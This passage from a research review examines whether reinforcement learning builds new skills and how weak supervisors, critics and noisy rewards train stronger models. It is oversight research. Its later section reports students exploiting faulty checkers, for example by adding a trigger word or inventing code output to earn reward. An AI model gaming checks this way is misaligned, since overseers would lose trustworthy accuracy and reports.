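After RL on two-function problems, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. RL on single functions alone had almost no effect on these longer problems. A copy of the model fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same two-function problems never got above 2.6% on three-function problems. So the improvement required both RL and practice at combining functions.

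An average of 5% before RL doesn't mean the skill was entirely absent, though. If the model had a 5% chance on every three-function problem, it would almost always solve each one at least once in 256 attempts. RL also substantially raised pass@k on difficult combinations where the starting model's pass@k was near zero, and this result matters more for telling RL-built skills from pretrained ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide this effect by mixing such problems with ones the base model can already solve, and they call the result a "reranking illusion".

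Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, they pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trained it with outcome-based RL. After RL, it could solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given many more attempts. The researchers knew exactly what the pretraining data contained and could check every rewriting step, so hidden exposure to the task is not a plausible explanation.

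Results on ordinary mathematics are harder to interpret. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL to checkpoints from that run. After only four billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32, though some runs at this early stage failed to improve. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before RL, RL still raised single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model how to solve the problems, leaving little for it to discover through RL.

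This is a good reason to use a student that has not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. It is weaker evidence that RL created the skill, because the largest k tested was 32. The AIME model in the table was still well ahead of its base at k = 64 but had lost its lead by k = 256, and the same could happen here at a larger k.

Cai and colleagues did test at k = 256. They started from a weakness in the usual RL method, which scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

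advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The researchers sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed, fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to a few of the hardest, and then applied RL to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this for three rounds.

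The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points on average, although individual results ranged from a gain of 24.4 points to a loss of 18.2. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed all 256 attempts at 538 problems, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable.

Two things make it hard to credit RL with all 226 newly solved problems. Some of the starting failures were probably bad luck, and a second set of 256 attempts by the same models would have solved a few of those problems. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so about 38 previously solved problems became unsolved. More importantly, each round included between 20 and 43 teacher-written solutions, and no comparison model received the solutions without the RL, so the new ability could have come partly from those solutions.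 The result shows that a training process that includes RL can extend what a model solves, but these problems would be poor examples of RL-built skills for a weak-to-strong experiment.

### What might reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement could come down to how close the training problems are to what the model can already do. RL learns from a group of G attempts only when some succeed and others fail, and Cai and colleagues give the probability of this as

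1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts, the probability of at least one success is over 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, about 8% for one it solves once in 100 tries, and less than 0.1% for one it solves once in 10,000. The model also learns nothing from problems so easy that every attempt succeeds. RL therefore has the best chance of adding a skill when the model can do the parts of a task and occasionally combines them correctly.

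This may explain why experiments on combining skills disagree. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to chain several calculations, each using the result of the one before. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. But they began RL with only two functions, where a model is much more likely to succeed by chance, so their model may have had more correct attempts to learn from.

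The content of the training problems also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the absence of combined problems in the training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports that explanation. It reports that training on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks, whereas training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%. Because these are average accuracies, they don't show whether the base model could already solve the chains occasionally.

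Longer training seems to help in some cases. When Du and colleagues ran RL for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under the grader that ignored format. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, and they cite *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) for the broader claim that prolonged RL can extend what a model can solve. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, pass@256 fell as training went on. More steps on problems the model already solves will probably just make it more consistent and less varied.

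The dispute is also partly about what counts as a new skill. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model chooses correctly half the time at each one, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy at each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 60% of the time. With twenty such steps, the base model would succeed about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any practical pass@k test to find a solution. It would be accurate to say either that RL had strengthened the model's existing preferences at each step or that it had created the skill of solving the whole problem.

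For weak-to-strong generalization, the whole solution is usually a more useful unit than the individual step, because the supervisor sees and judges whole solutions. Individual steps still matter for the pessimistic reading, since a long solution could be far beyond the base model's ability even if every step is familiar from human text.

### A sorting rule

Ordinary mathematics benchmarks are a poor place to look for RL-built skills, because base models can often solve the problems with enough attempts and outsiders usually can't check the developer's pretraining text. A workable rule is to count a skill as RL-built only if it meets three conditions.

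1. The task is synthetic and absent from the pretraining text. The model may learn the components beforehand, but the experimenter withholds the combination until RL. Teacher-written solutions to the combined task are not allowed at any stage.
2. The model fails before RL at a stated k. A reasonable minimum is 256 attempts on each of 200 new problems, with answers that are hard to guess. After RL, the model should solve a substantial share of the same problems on the first attempt.
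3. The experimenter checks for contamination. An untouched copy of the model should do no better than guessing on the invented components, and no test problem should appear in the fine-tuning or RL data.

Testing many problems makes the second condition much stricter than making 256 attempts at one. If all 51,200 attempts fail, the model's average success rate is almost certainly below 0.006%. An RL model that solved 30% of the problems at the first attempt would be at least 5,000 times as likely to succeed. If the model solves a few problems before RL, the task may still be usable, but the experimenter should remove those problems and test the rest again with fresh samples, because the model will have failed some of them only by chance.

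The precautions about prompts and answer formats for the untuned baseline also apply here, and some prompts should include solved examples of the components. The effect of the single word "Alright" in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much skill an unhelpful prompt can hide. It is also worth trying more than one sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are.

The best way to check for contamination is to use a model whose pretraining data the experimenter can search, or a small model trained from scratch, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did. Otherwise, newly generated functions with random names are a good substitute. Looking at how the model solves problems can provide a further check. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, and drew each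 solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had trained on, and problems with tree shapes it had not seen. This is evidence that it had learned to reuse the smaller calculations, which a pass@k score alone would not show.

Problems that the base model solves reliably belong with the pretrained skills. Those it solves only once or twice in 256 attempts fit neither group well, so it is better to report them separately. They could still be useful, because if recovery from weak labels fell steadily with the base model's success rate, rarity would explain the decline better than RL would.

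The rule identifies skills that a model could not use before RL, but it cannot guarantee that those skills rest on ideas no human has written about, which is the case that matters most for the pessimistic reading. Applying one function to the result of another, for example, is a common idea in programming, so a skill based on it could pass every part of the test even if the model had seen the concept many times in pretraining.

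## Training a strong model on a weak model's reasoning

In mathematics, a weak model's reasoning traces contain far more information for the strong student than yes-or-no labels do, but also many more mistakes to copy. Researchers have found several ways to keep the useful parts of the traces. Most of these methods need correct answers at some point, which seriously limits their use for supervising models on problems whose answers nobody knows.

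### Keeping the solutions two models agree on

In an early attempt, *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used Llama2-70b as the strong student and three models with between two and seven billion parameters as weak supervisors. Each supervisor learned from correct solutions to half of the training problems. The student saw only the questions from the other half and the supervisor's attempts at them.

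Fine-tuning a student on all of its supervisor's solutions worked badly. The smallest supervisor, Gemma-2b, solved 25.2% of the GSM8K test problems, and its student solved only 29.0%. On MATH, the harder set, the student solved 10.0% and the supervisor 11.6%. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the student in two stages.

1. The student solved each problem itself, with four of the supervisor's solutions in the prompt as examples. Where the two models reached the same final answer, the researchers kept their solutions and fine-tuned the student on them.
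2. The improved student answered each question ten times. If at least six of the answers matched, the researchers treated that answer as correct. They then paired a solution that reached it with one that didn't, taking one of the two from the supervisor, and trained the student to prefer the solution with the favoured answer.

With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, the best student scored 60.1% on GSM8K after the first stage and 64.5% after the second. The strong ceiling, from fine-tuning on correct solutions, was about 72%. Gains on MATH were much smaller. The second stage added one or two points with one training objective, for final scores of 15% to 17%, and lowered accuracy with another. In a further test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one on OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems. The student scored 12.5% with plain imitation and 15.7% after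 both stages, a difference of ten problems out of 313.

Most of the improvement on GSM8K didn't require any training, though. The untuned student scored 18.4% when the prompt only told it to think step by step, and 56.5% when the prompt included four of Gemma-2b's unchecked solutions. First-stage fine-tuning added less than four more points. The PGR of about 75% therefore mostly reflects how easily a few examples brought out the skill, which fits the few-shot prompting objection to the original weak-to-strong experiments. The first stage closed about a quarter of the gap between the four-example score and the ceiling, and the two stages together closed about half.

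Neither student had gone through outcome-based RL, so these results concern a skill from pretraining. The agreement filter is still relevant to skills learned through RL, because it doesn't require correct answers to the problems the student trains on.

### Imitating a supervisor trained with RL

Yuan and colleagues ran the substitution experiment described earlier, in which students imitated supervisors trained with RL. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and their supervisors were models from the same family with between 0.5 and 14 billion. Each supervisor wrote one solution to every problem in the harder levels of the MATH training set. They then fine-tuned students on all of these solutions, only those with a correct final answer, or only those with a wrong one. They tested the students on four sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set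 of 198 difficult science questions. They report recovery as PGR, with the RL-trained copy of the student as the ceiling.

Yuan and colleagues published the work in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. In the abstract, they report recovering close to 94% of the gains from RL. That figure comes from the seven-billion-parameter student on MATH-500. The student scored 60.2% before any training and 80.2% after RL. The table gives all four of this student's MATH-500 scores in per cent, with the share of gain measured from its own starting point.

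| Weak supervisor | Supervisor's score | Traces used | Student after training | Reported recovery | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2 | All | 52.0 | 41% | −0.41 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2 | Correct answers only | 69.2 | 77% | 0.45 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0 | All | 71.2 | 58% | 0.55 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0 | Correct answers only | 79.0 | 94% | 0.94 |

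The 94% figure changes little with the new baseline because the larger supervisor and the untuned student scored almost the same. The 41% figure no longer holds, because training made that student worse. That student also fell from 25.6% to 16.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, so its loss on MATH-500 was probably not due to chance.

The baseline may understate the student's ability. On GPQA Diamond the untuned student scored 14.1%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, presumably because it often failed to give an answer that the grading program could read. Training on traces with wrong final answers raised its score to 35.9%, slightly higher than training on traces with correct ones did. Since all the traces were about mathematics, much of the gain in science probably came from learning to work through a question and finish with a clear answer. If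 the student had the same problem on MATH-500, some of its 18.8-point gain there would also come from better formatting.

### Where the correct answers come in

The filter behind the 94% result discards traces whose answers don't match the true answer. On MATH-500, filtering added 7.8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor and 17.2 points with the smaller one, where it turned a loss into a gain. The true answers therefore helped more when the supervisor was weaker, but people supervising a superhuman model would often have no true answers to filter with.

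Agreement between two models could replace true answers as a filter, and Yang and colleagues compared the two. They fine-tuned students on the supervisor's solutions alone. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor on GSM8K, the student scored 29.0% without a filter, 42.9% with the agreement filter and 46.4% with true answers. On MATH, the scores were 10.0%, 11.0% and 15.6%. With Mistral-7b as the supervisor on MATH, the agreement filter did worse than no filter (12.4% against 14.4%). Agreement therefore seems to work well when the models can already solve many of the problems, but poorly on hard problems, where a filter is most needed.

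*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a different kind of filter, a neural network that predicts from the weak supervisor's internal activity whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct. This could help with reasoning traces if a network trained on problems with known answers were also reliable on harder ones.

Correct answers also reached the students through the supervisors, which had all learned to solve MATH problems by RL. As a control, Yuan and colleagues also tested supervisors of up to 32 billion parameters that had not had RL. Unfiltered traces from the 32-billion-parameter model raised the seven-billion-parameter student from 60.2% to 67.2% on MATH-500, while the RL-trained supervisor with 1.5 billion parameters raised it to 71.2%. The student could therefore gain seven of the eleven points from a supervisor without RL. The other four points amount to 20 problems out of 500, each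 attempted once, so chance may account for part of the difference. On AMC, a school competition, the student rose from 40.0% to 52.5% with the RL-trained supervisor but did not improve with the larger one. That is a difference of five problems out of 40.

Training on only the traces with wrong answers raised the same student to 70.2% on MATH-500, almost as much as training on the full set. A student with 14 billion parameters rose from 62.2% to 78.2% on wrong-answer traces, close to the 80.6% it reached through RL. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the correctness of the final answer. This looks more like elicitation than teaching, and it fits the pass@k evidence that base models can often already solve such problems in some of their attempts. But a long solution can reach a wrong answer through one error among many sound steps. The supervisor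 that wrote these solutions was also trained with RL, so discarding its correct solutions doesn't remove what it learned from correct answers.

The experiment shows that imitation can come close to RL when correct answers have shaped both the supervisor and the data. Because it uses a substitution design, it offers no direct evidence about eliciting a skill built by RL. It also did not test whether the base models lacked the skill beforehand.

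### Transferring what RL changed in a small model

A small model's solutions reflect both what it learned from RL and the limits of its size. A student that imitates them takes on both. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, separate the two by comparing the small model with its own version from before RL. Each token gets a reward:

reward = log(probability after RL) − log(probability before RL)

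Suppose that at some point in a solution, RL had raised the small model's probability of writing "check" from 2% to 8%. The reward for that word is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. If RL had lowered the probability from 8% to 2%, the reward would be about −1.4. At this stage, the larger model writes its own solutions, and nobody checks the final answers. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the larger model's original behaviour.

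RL had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 28.5% to 51.3%. Transferring that change improved three other models on the same test: Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3%, R1-Distill-7B from 56.7% to 63.1%, and Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. The last two already scored higher than the small model did after RL. Training R1-Distill-7B to match the small model's outputs directly instead lowered its score to about 50%. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 320 hours on 32 GPUs for a long RL run on the seven-billion-parameter model. In most comparisons, running RL on a small model and transferring the change gave better results than running the same number of RL steps on the larger model.

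This is a substitution design, since the change in the small model takes the place of the correct-answer reward. But that change carries the reward with it. RL of this kind usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, then

log(probability after RL / probability before RL) = reward / β − constant

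where the probabilities are for a whole answer and the constant is the same for every answer to a given problem. The two versions of the small model therefore hold a copy of the reward that trained it, and the student receives a signal derived from correct answers without seeing any.

Feng and colleagues found that the copy becomes unreliable when the student writes text that the small model would hardly ever produce. For Qwen3-1.7B, training on solutions of up to 2,000 tokens gave an average AIME score of 48.8%, compared with 45.6% for solutions of up to 6,000 tokens. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) describes a follow-up method that adjusts the signal's strength at each point in a solution, again without checking answers during the transfer.

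The students in these experiments were also already reasoning models rather than plain base models. This was true of the Qwen3 students and of R1-Distill-7B, which had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained with RL. The gains therefore show that a small model's RL can improve a model that already reasons well, but not how much of a new skill would transfer to a model that lacks it.

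*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related method that comes nearer to comparing the two origins of skill. The method takes the difference between two small models' scores for each possible next token, adds it to the scores of a larger student, and trains the student to match the combined scores on its own solutions. Yu, Xu and colleagues tested three sources for the difference, each with Qwen3-8B as the student. The first was a four-billion-parameter model before and after RL. The second was a pair of models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, whose difference reflects size. The third was a single four-billion-parameter model, given a correct hint in one case and a wrong hint in the other. The RL difference raised the student's average on four mathematics competitions from 17.0% to 51.8%, but the size difference raised it only to 23.0%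 and the hints only to 18.4%.

The comparison is too uneven to show that weak supervision works better for skills from RL than for skills from pretraining, which would contradict the pessimistic reading. RL had improved the small model by 33.9 points, whereas the two models of different sizes were only 13.2 points apart. The RL-trained supervisor also scored 48.8% on its own, far above the untuned student, so it was weaker only in the sense that it was smaller. Finally, the experiment varied the source of the supervision, while the pessimistic reading concerns the source of the student's skill.

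The student's low starting score is also misleading. Yu and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, and measured 26.1% on the 2024 AIME and 21.1% on the 2025 AIME. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same model solved 71.7% of the problems from those two years with thinking mode on. After training on the RL difference, the student reached 68.9% and 60.1% without thinking mode. It very likely already had most of the skill and learned to use it without that mode. This part of the study is therefore closer to an elicitation design, with thinking mode corresponding to the password. The result is encouraging for elicitation, but the supervision again came from a model that had learned from correct answers.

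Another group, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), later compared these methods in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. They used RL-trained supervisors with four billion parameters and students with eight billion. They tested the models on the AIME and two kinds of computer-generated puzzle, Knights & Knaves (working out who is lying) and String Manipulation (transforming sequences of letters). For the puzzles, the students were base models. Scores are percentages.

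| Model or method | AIME 2024 | Knights & Knaves | String Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned student | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Weak supervisor | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
| RL with correct answers | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
| Correct traces only (Yuan and colleagues) | 45.4 | 62.5 | 38.0 |
| Change from RL as reward (Feng and colleagues) | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 |
| Change from RL added to scores (Yu and colleagues) | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 |

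The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they favour methods that learn quickly, and the RL row is not a true ceiling. Feng and colleagues' method did noticeably worse here than in their own experiments, even though Park and colleagues used the original settings. Park and colleagues suggest the method is sensitive to the strength of the transferred change. Their own method, which uses a small model's RL to speed up ordinary RL on the larger one, averaged 60.8% across the three tasks, compared with 49.2% for the best transfer method in the table. It keeps the correct-answer reward throughout, so the student can still learn things its supervisor never learned.

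The String Manipulation column is the most relevant to RL-built skills, because the base model started at only 3%. Both transfer methods raised it to around 30% or more, not far from the average under RL, without checking its answers. But a model can have a skill despite a low average, as the combined-functions experiment showed. Without a pass@k test on the base model, we can't tell whether these methods transferred a new skill or made a rare success common.

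### Suggesting revisions instead of answers

A supervisor that can't solve a problem may still detect that a solution skips a case. Jin and colleagues use this idea to train a strong model. The strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The researchers keep a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. To teach the strong model to apply the advice without receiving it, they then train it, with no critique in its prompt, to assign each token of its original answer the probability it would assign with the critique in the prompt.

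The reasoning experiment used a 4-billion-parameter base model as the student and a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the critic. The student was trained on 129 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and tested on another 121. Its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth pass through the data, then fell to 39.3% after the tenth. Choosing the best pass by its test score exaggerates the benefit, since only about one percentage point of the gain remained after the tenth pass. The gain was larger for instruction following, where a 14-billion-parameter student improved from 61.6% to 68.7% at its best.

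The reasoning experiment resembles a substitution design because the student had not had RL, but it did not include an RL-trained version of the student as a ceiling. Answering science questions also depends heavily on knowledge from pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about skills learned through RL. The filter also relies on correct answers, as before.

Jin and colleagues also tested critiques without any training, which avoids the filter. For this test, the student was Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, so it already had a strong reasoning skill, as in an elicitation design. The critic had 1.7 billion parameters and solved only 40.0% of the AIME problems itself. Its critiques raised the student's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

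Even that small gain may come from the second look that revising gives the student, rather than from the content of the critiques. The researchers did not test revision without a critique. In their instruction-following test, however, they reused a critique that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. The student still met the instructions at least once in 16 attempts on 88.0% of the prompts, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.8% with ordinary critiques. On science questions, the harmful critiques removed the whole benefit, so their content evidently matters for some tasks.

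*Allspark* (2026) gives the weak model a larger role. A small RL-trained model and a stronger one take turns continuing the same chain of reasoning, and the stronger one writes the final answer. The stronger model's weights stay fixed, as they did in the AIME test with critiques. Such experiments measure a strong model's performance with a weak model's help, whereas PGR measures its performance alone after training.

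## Using weak labels as the reward in reinforcement learning

A student that imitates a weak model's reasoning traces can learn bad methods along with good ones. In RL, the student writes its own solutions and the weak supervisor only judges them, so the student could learn a method that the supervisor could never have written itself. However, whenever the supervisor misjudges a solution, the student receives the wrong reward.

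### One training step with a weak judge

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL method that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break each training step into four parts. With a weak supervisor, they work like this:

1. The student writes a group of attempts at one problem, often eight.
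2. The weak supervisor gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. This step replaces the correct-answer check, and nothing else changes.
3. The training program works out each attempt's advantage as usual: its reward minus the group average, divided by the spread (standard deviation).
4. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative one less so.

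Suppose three of the student's eight attempts are correct. The supervisor accepts two of the correct attempts and one of the five wrong ones. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

| Attempts | Supervisor's verdict | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | Accept | +1.29 |
| 1 correct | Reject | −0.77 |
| 1 wrong | Accept | +1.29 |
| 4 wrong | Reject | −0.77 |

Two of the eight attempts push the student the wrong way, but the advantages total +1.81 for the correct attempts and −1.81 for the wrong ones, so the update as a whole favours correct answers. A worse supervisor that accepted one of the three correct attempts and three of the five wrong ones would reverse this, with totals of −1 for the correct attempts and +1 for the wrong ones.

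A weak supervisor can also write an answer key instead of judging each attempt. If its answer to a problem is wrong, no correct attempt earns a reward. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the student sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. An active label reinforces the mistake. With an inactive label, every attempt scores 0, so the student learns nothing from the problem. A supervisor therefore does more harm when it makes the same mistakes as the student than when it makes different ones.

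### The threshold for learning in the right direction

Rad and colleagues' main result, from January 2026, is that the direction of learning depends on a single number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the supervisor accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For the first supervisor above, J is 2/3 − 1/5, or 0.467. For the worse one it is 1/3 − 3/5, or −0.267. The analysis shows that

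average advantage of correct attempts − average advantage of wrong attempts = J / spread of rewards

In the first example, the correct attempts average +0.60 and the wrong ones −0.36. The gap of 0.96 is J (0.467) divided by the spread (0.484). Since the spread is never negative, the sign of J determines whether correct or wrong answers gain. Training improves the student if J is above zero and makes it worse if J is below zero. If J is zero, the student's accuracy drifts without direction.

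Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming problems with a three-billion-parameter model that started at about 12.8%. They had a full set of tests for each problem and randomly flipped the results to imitate a worse judge.

| J | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
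| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The results fit the threshold well, although the collapse in the last row may be partly an artefact of the software giving overlong answers a reward of zero. The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones.

The theory also predicts that training with any J above zero eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect judge, only more slowly. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, too early to confirm this. Many RL runs penalize the student for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the student's accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so more training would not close the gap with a perfect judge.

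This matters for comparing common skills with rare ones. If p is the student's chance of giving a wrong answer, the formula for the speed of learning is

speed ∝ (J / spread of rewards) × p² × (1 − p)²

For the first supervisor, the formula predicts that the student learns about half as fast as with a perfect judge on a problem it solves half the time, and almost nine times slower on a problem it solves once in 100 attempts. In those 100 attempts, the supervisor would accept about 20 wrong answers and would often reject the only correct one. With a fixed training budget, weak rewards would therefore recover less of a rare skill than of a common one, even if it made no difference whether the skill came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

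### When a good average hides a bad judge

The threshold applies to each problem separately, so a supervisor that does well on average can still fall below it on a whole class of problems. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones on 80 ordinary questions, for a J of 0.8. On 20 questions that need an unfamiliar method, it accepts 30% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, for a J of −0.3. If the student is equally accurate on both types, the overall J is 0.78 − 0.20, or 0.58. Despite the positive overall J, training on the unfamiliar questions is more likely to reward a wrong answer than a correct one. These are probably the questions that need a skill built by RL.

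Learning on the correctly labelled questions could offset some of this damage, because the model uses the same weights for every question. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model with half of the labels wrong, its accuracy on the mislabelled problems at first rose almost as fast as on the others, and only later fell behind. But this depends on whether both groups can be solved with similar methods. The model can't learn a skill from the correctly labelled questions if that skill is useful only where the supervisor is wrong.

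Judges make more mistakes on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that tested a judge without an answer key. The judge rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. If the 49% and 17% figures applied to the same problems, the judge would accept 51% of correct answers and 83% of wrong ones, so J would be −0.32. The experiment did not involve RL, but its setup is close to that of a weak supervisor judging a much stronger student.

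A student can also learn to exploit a consistent error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the student put it at the start of mostly sound solutions, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the student began writing code and making up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a perfect checker. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the student learned to produce those answers, so measuring J before training would not have revealed the danger.

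Not every consistent error leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined real programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The tests did not accept wrong programs more often over 800 training steps. The harm depends on whether the student can find a pattern that reliably earns the reward.

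### Pretraining exposure and tolerance of wrong labels

Rahman and colleagues come closest to comparing weak rewards on familiar and unfamiliar skills. They chose three subjects by how much of each appears in ordinary pretraining text: mathematics (a lot), science (a moderate amount) and two kinds of computer-generated graph puzzle (very little). The student models came from two families, Qwen and Llama. The Qwen models had much more pretraining on mathematics, and one version had been pretrained on an extra trillion tokens of it.

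The researchers corrupted the answer key for a chosen share of up to 2,048 training problems. For each corrupted problem, they sampled 96 answers from the student and used its most frequent wrong answer as the label. These were active wrong labels, the harmful kind. With up to 30% of labels corrupted, most students did about as well as with a clean key. Beyond that, the results diverged:

| Student and subject | Effect of wrong labels | Steps until reward levelled off | Gain by that point |
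|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Still improved at 70% | 302 | 29.7 points on MATH-500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science | Still improved at 70% | 268 | 14.5 points on SCP-Hard |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, graph puzzles | Degraded at 50% | 150 | 8.3 points on Quantum Lock |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | Degraded at 50% | 55 | 10.8 points on MATH-500 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, science | Degraded at 50% | 61 | 1.8 points on SCP-Hard |

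The last two columns come from separate runs with only eight training problems, all correctly labelled. Rahman and colleagues define "saturation" as the point where the training reward first reaches 99% of its maximum. Students that took longer to saturate generally improved more on new problems and tolerated more wrong labels. A student that saturates quickly has probably memorized the answers. When Llama trained on mathematics, its reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong labels as with correct ones, so it was evidently not using mathematical understanding to fit the labels.

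Llama saturated early even though its answers were more varied than Qwen's, which suggests that it had not simply run out of different approaches to try. In mathematics, many of its correct answers came from unfaithful reasoning, meaning steps that did not logically support the final answer. Faithfulness was a less useful measure in the other two subjects, because all the models scored highly on it in science, and Qwen and Llama were about equal on graph puzzles. The variety of a model's faithful solutions matched the results better in all three subjects. Another language model made these judgements, with only a small human check.

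Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides pretraining, and the Llama students had already learned to follow instructions while the Qwen students were base models. Rahman and colleagues therefore tried to fix a Llama model. They continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B-Base on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned both this version and the original on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces that ended in correct answers or only the final written solutions. They trained each of the four resulting models with RL under three separate conditions, using only eight problems, labels that were 70% wrong, or the student's own majority answer as the label.

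The version with both the extra pretraining and the reasoning traces improved most in all three settings. With only eight problems or majority-vote labels, the traces were necessary, and the version given extra pretraining and then trained on final solutions improved little. With 70% wrong labels, neither version without the extra pretraining made meaningful progress, including the one trained on traces. This result is the study's strongest evidence that pretraining itself affects how well a model learns from a bad reward.

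It supports a limited form of the pessimistic reading, in which weak rewards work best where pretraining has prepared the student. But it doesn't compare a pretrained skill with an RL-built one. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each problem and kept only problems that the student solved between 1 and 15 times, so no skill was completely absent. They used larger models for the graph puzzles because the smaller ones never solved any. The students had not been through RL beforehand, so this is a substitution design. The wrong labels came from the students themselves rather than from a weaker model.

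### The dispute over wrong labels

Other work from the same spring reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on programming with a checker altered to make errors. When it rejected 30% of correct programs and accepted 30% of wrong ones, the best score during training was 0.869, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as they added wrong labels, by 1.5 points with 10% wrong and 9.8 points with all wrong.

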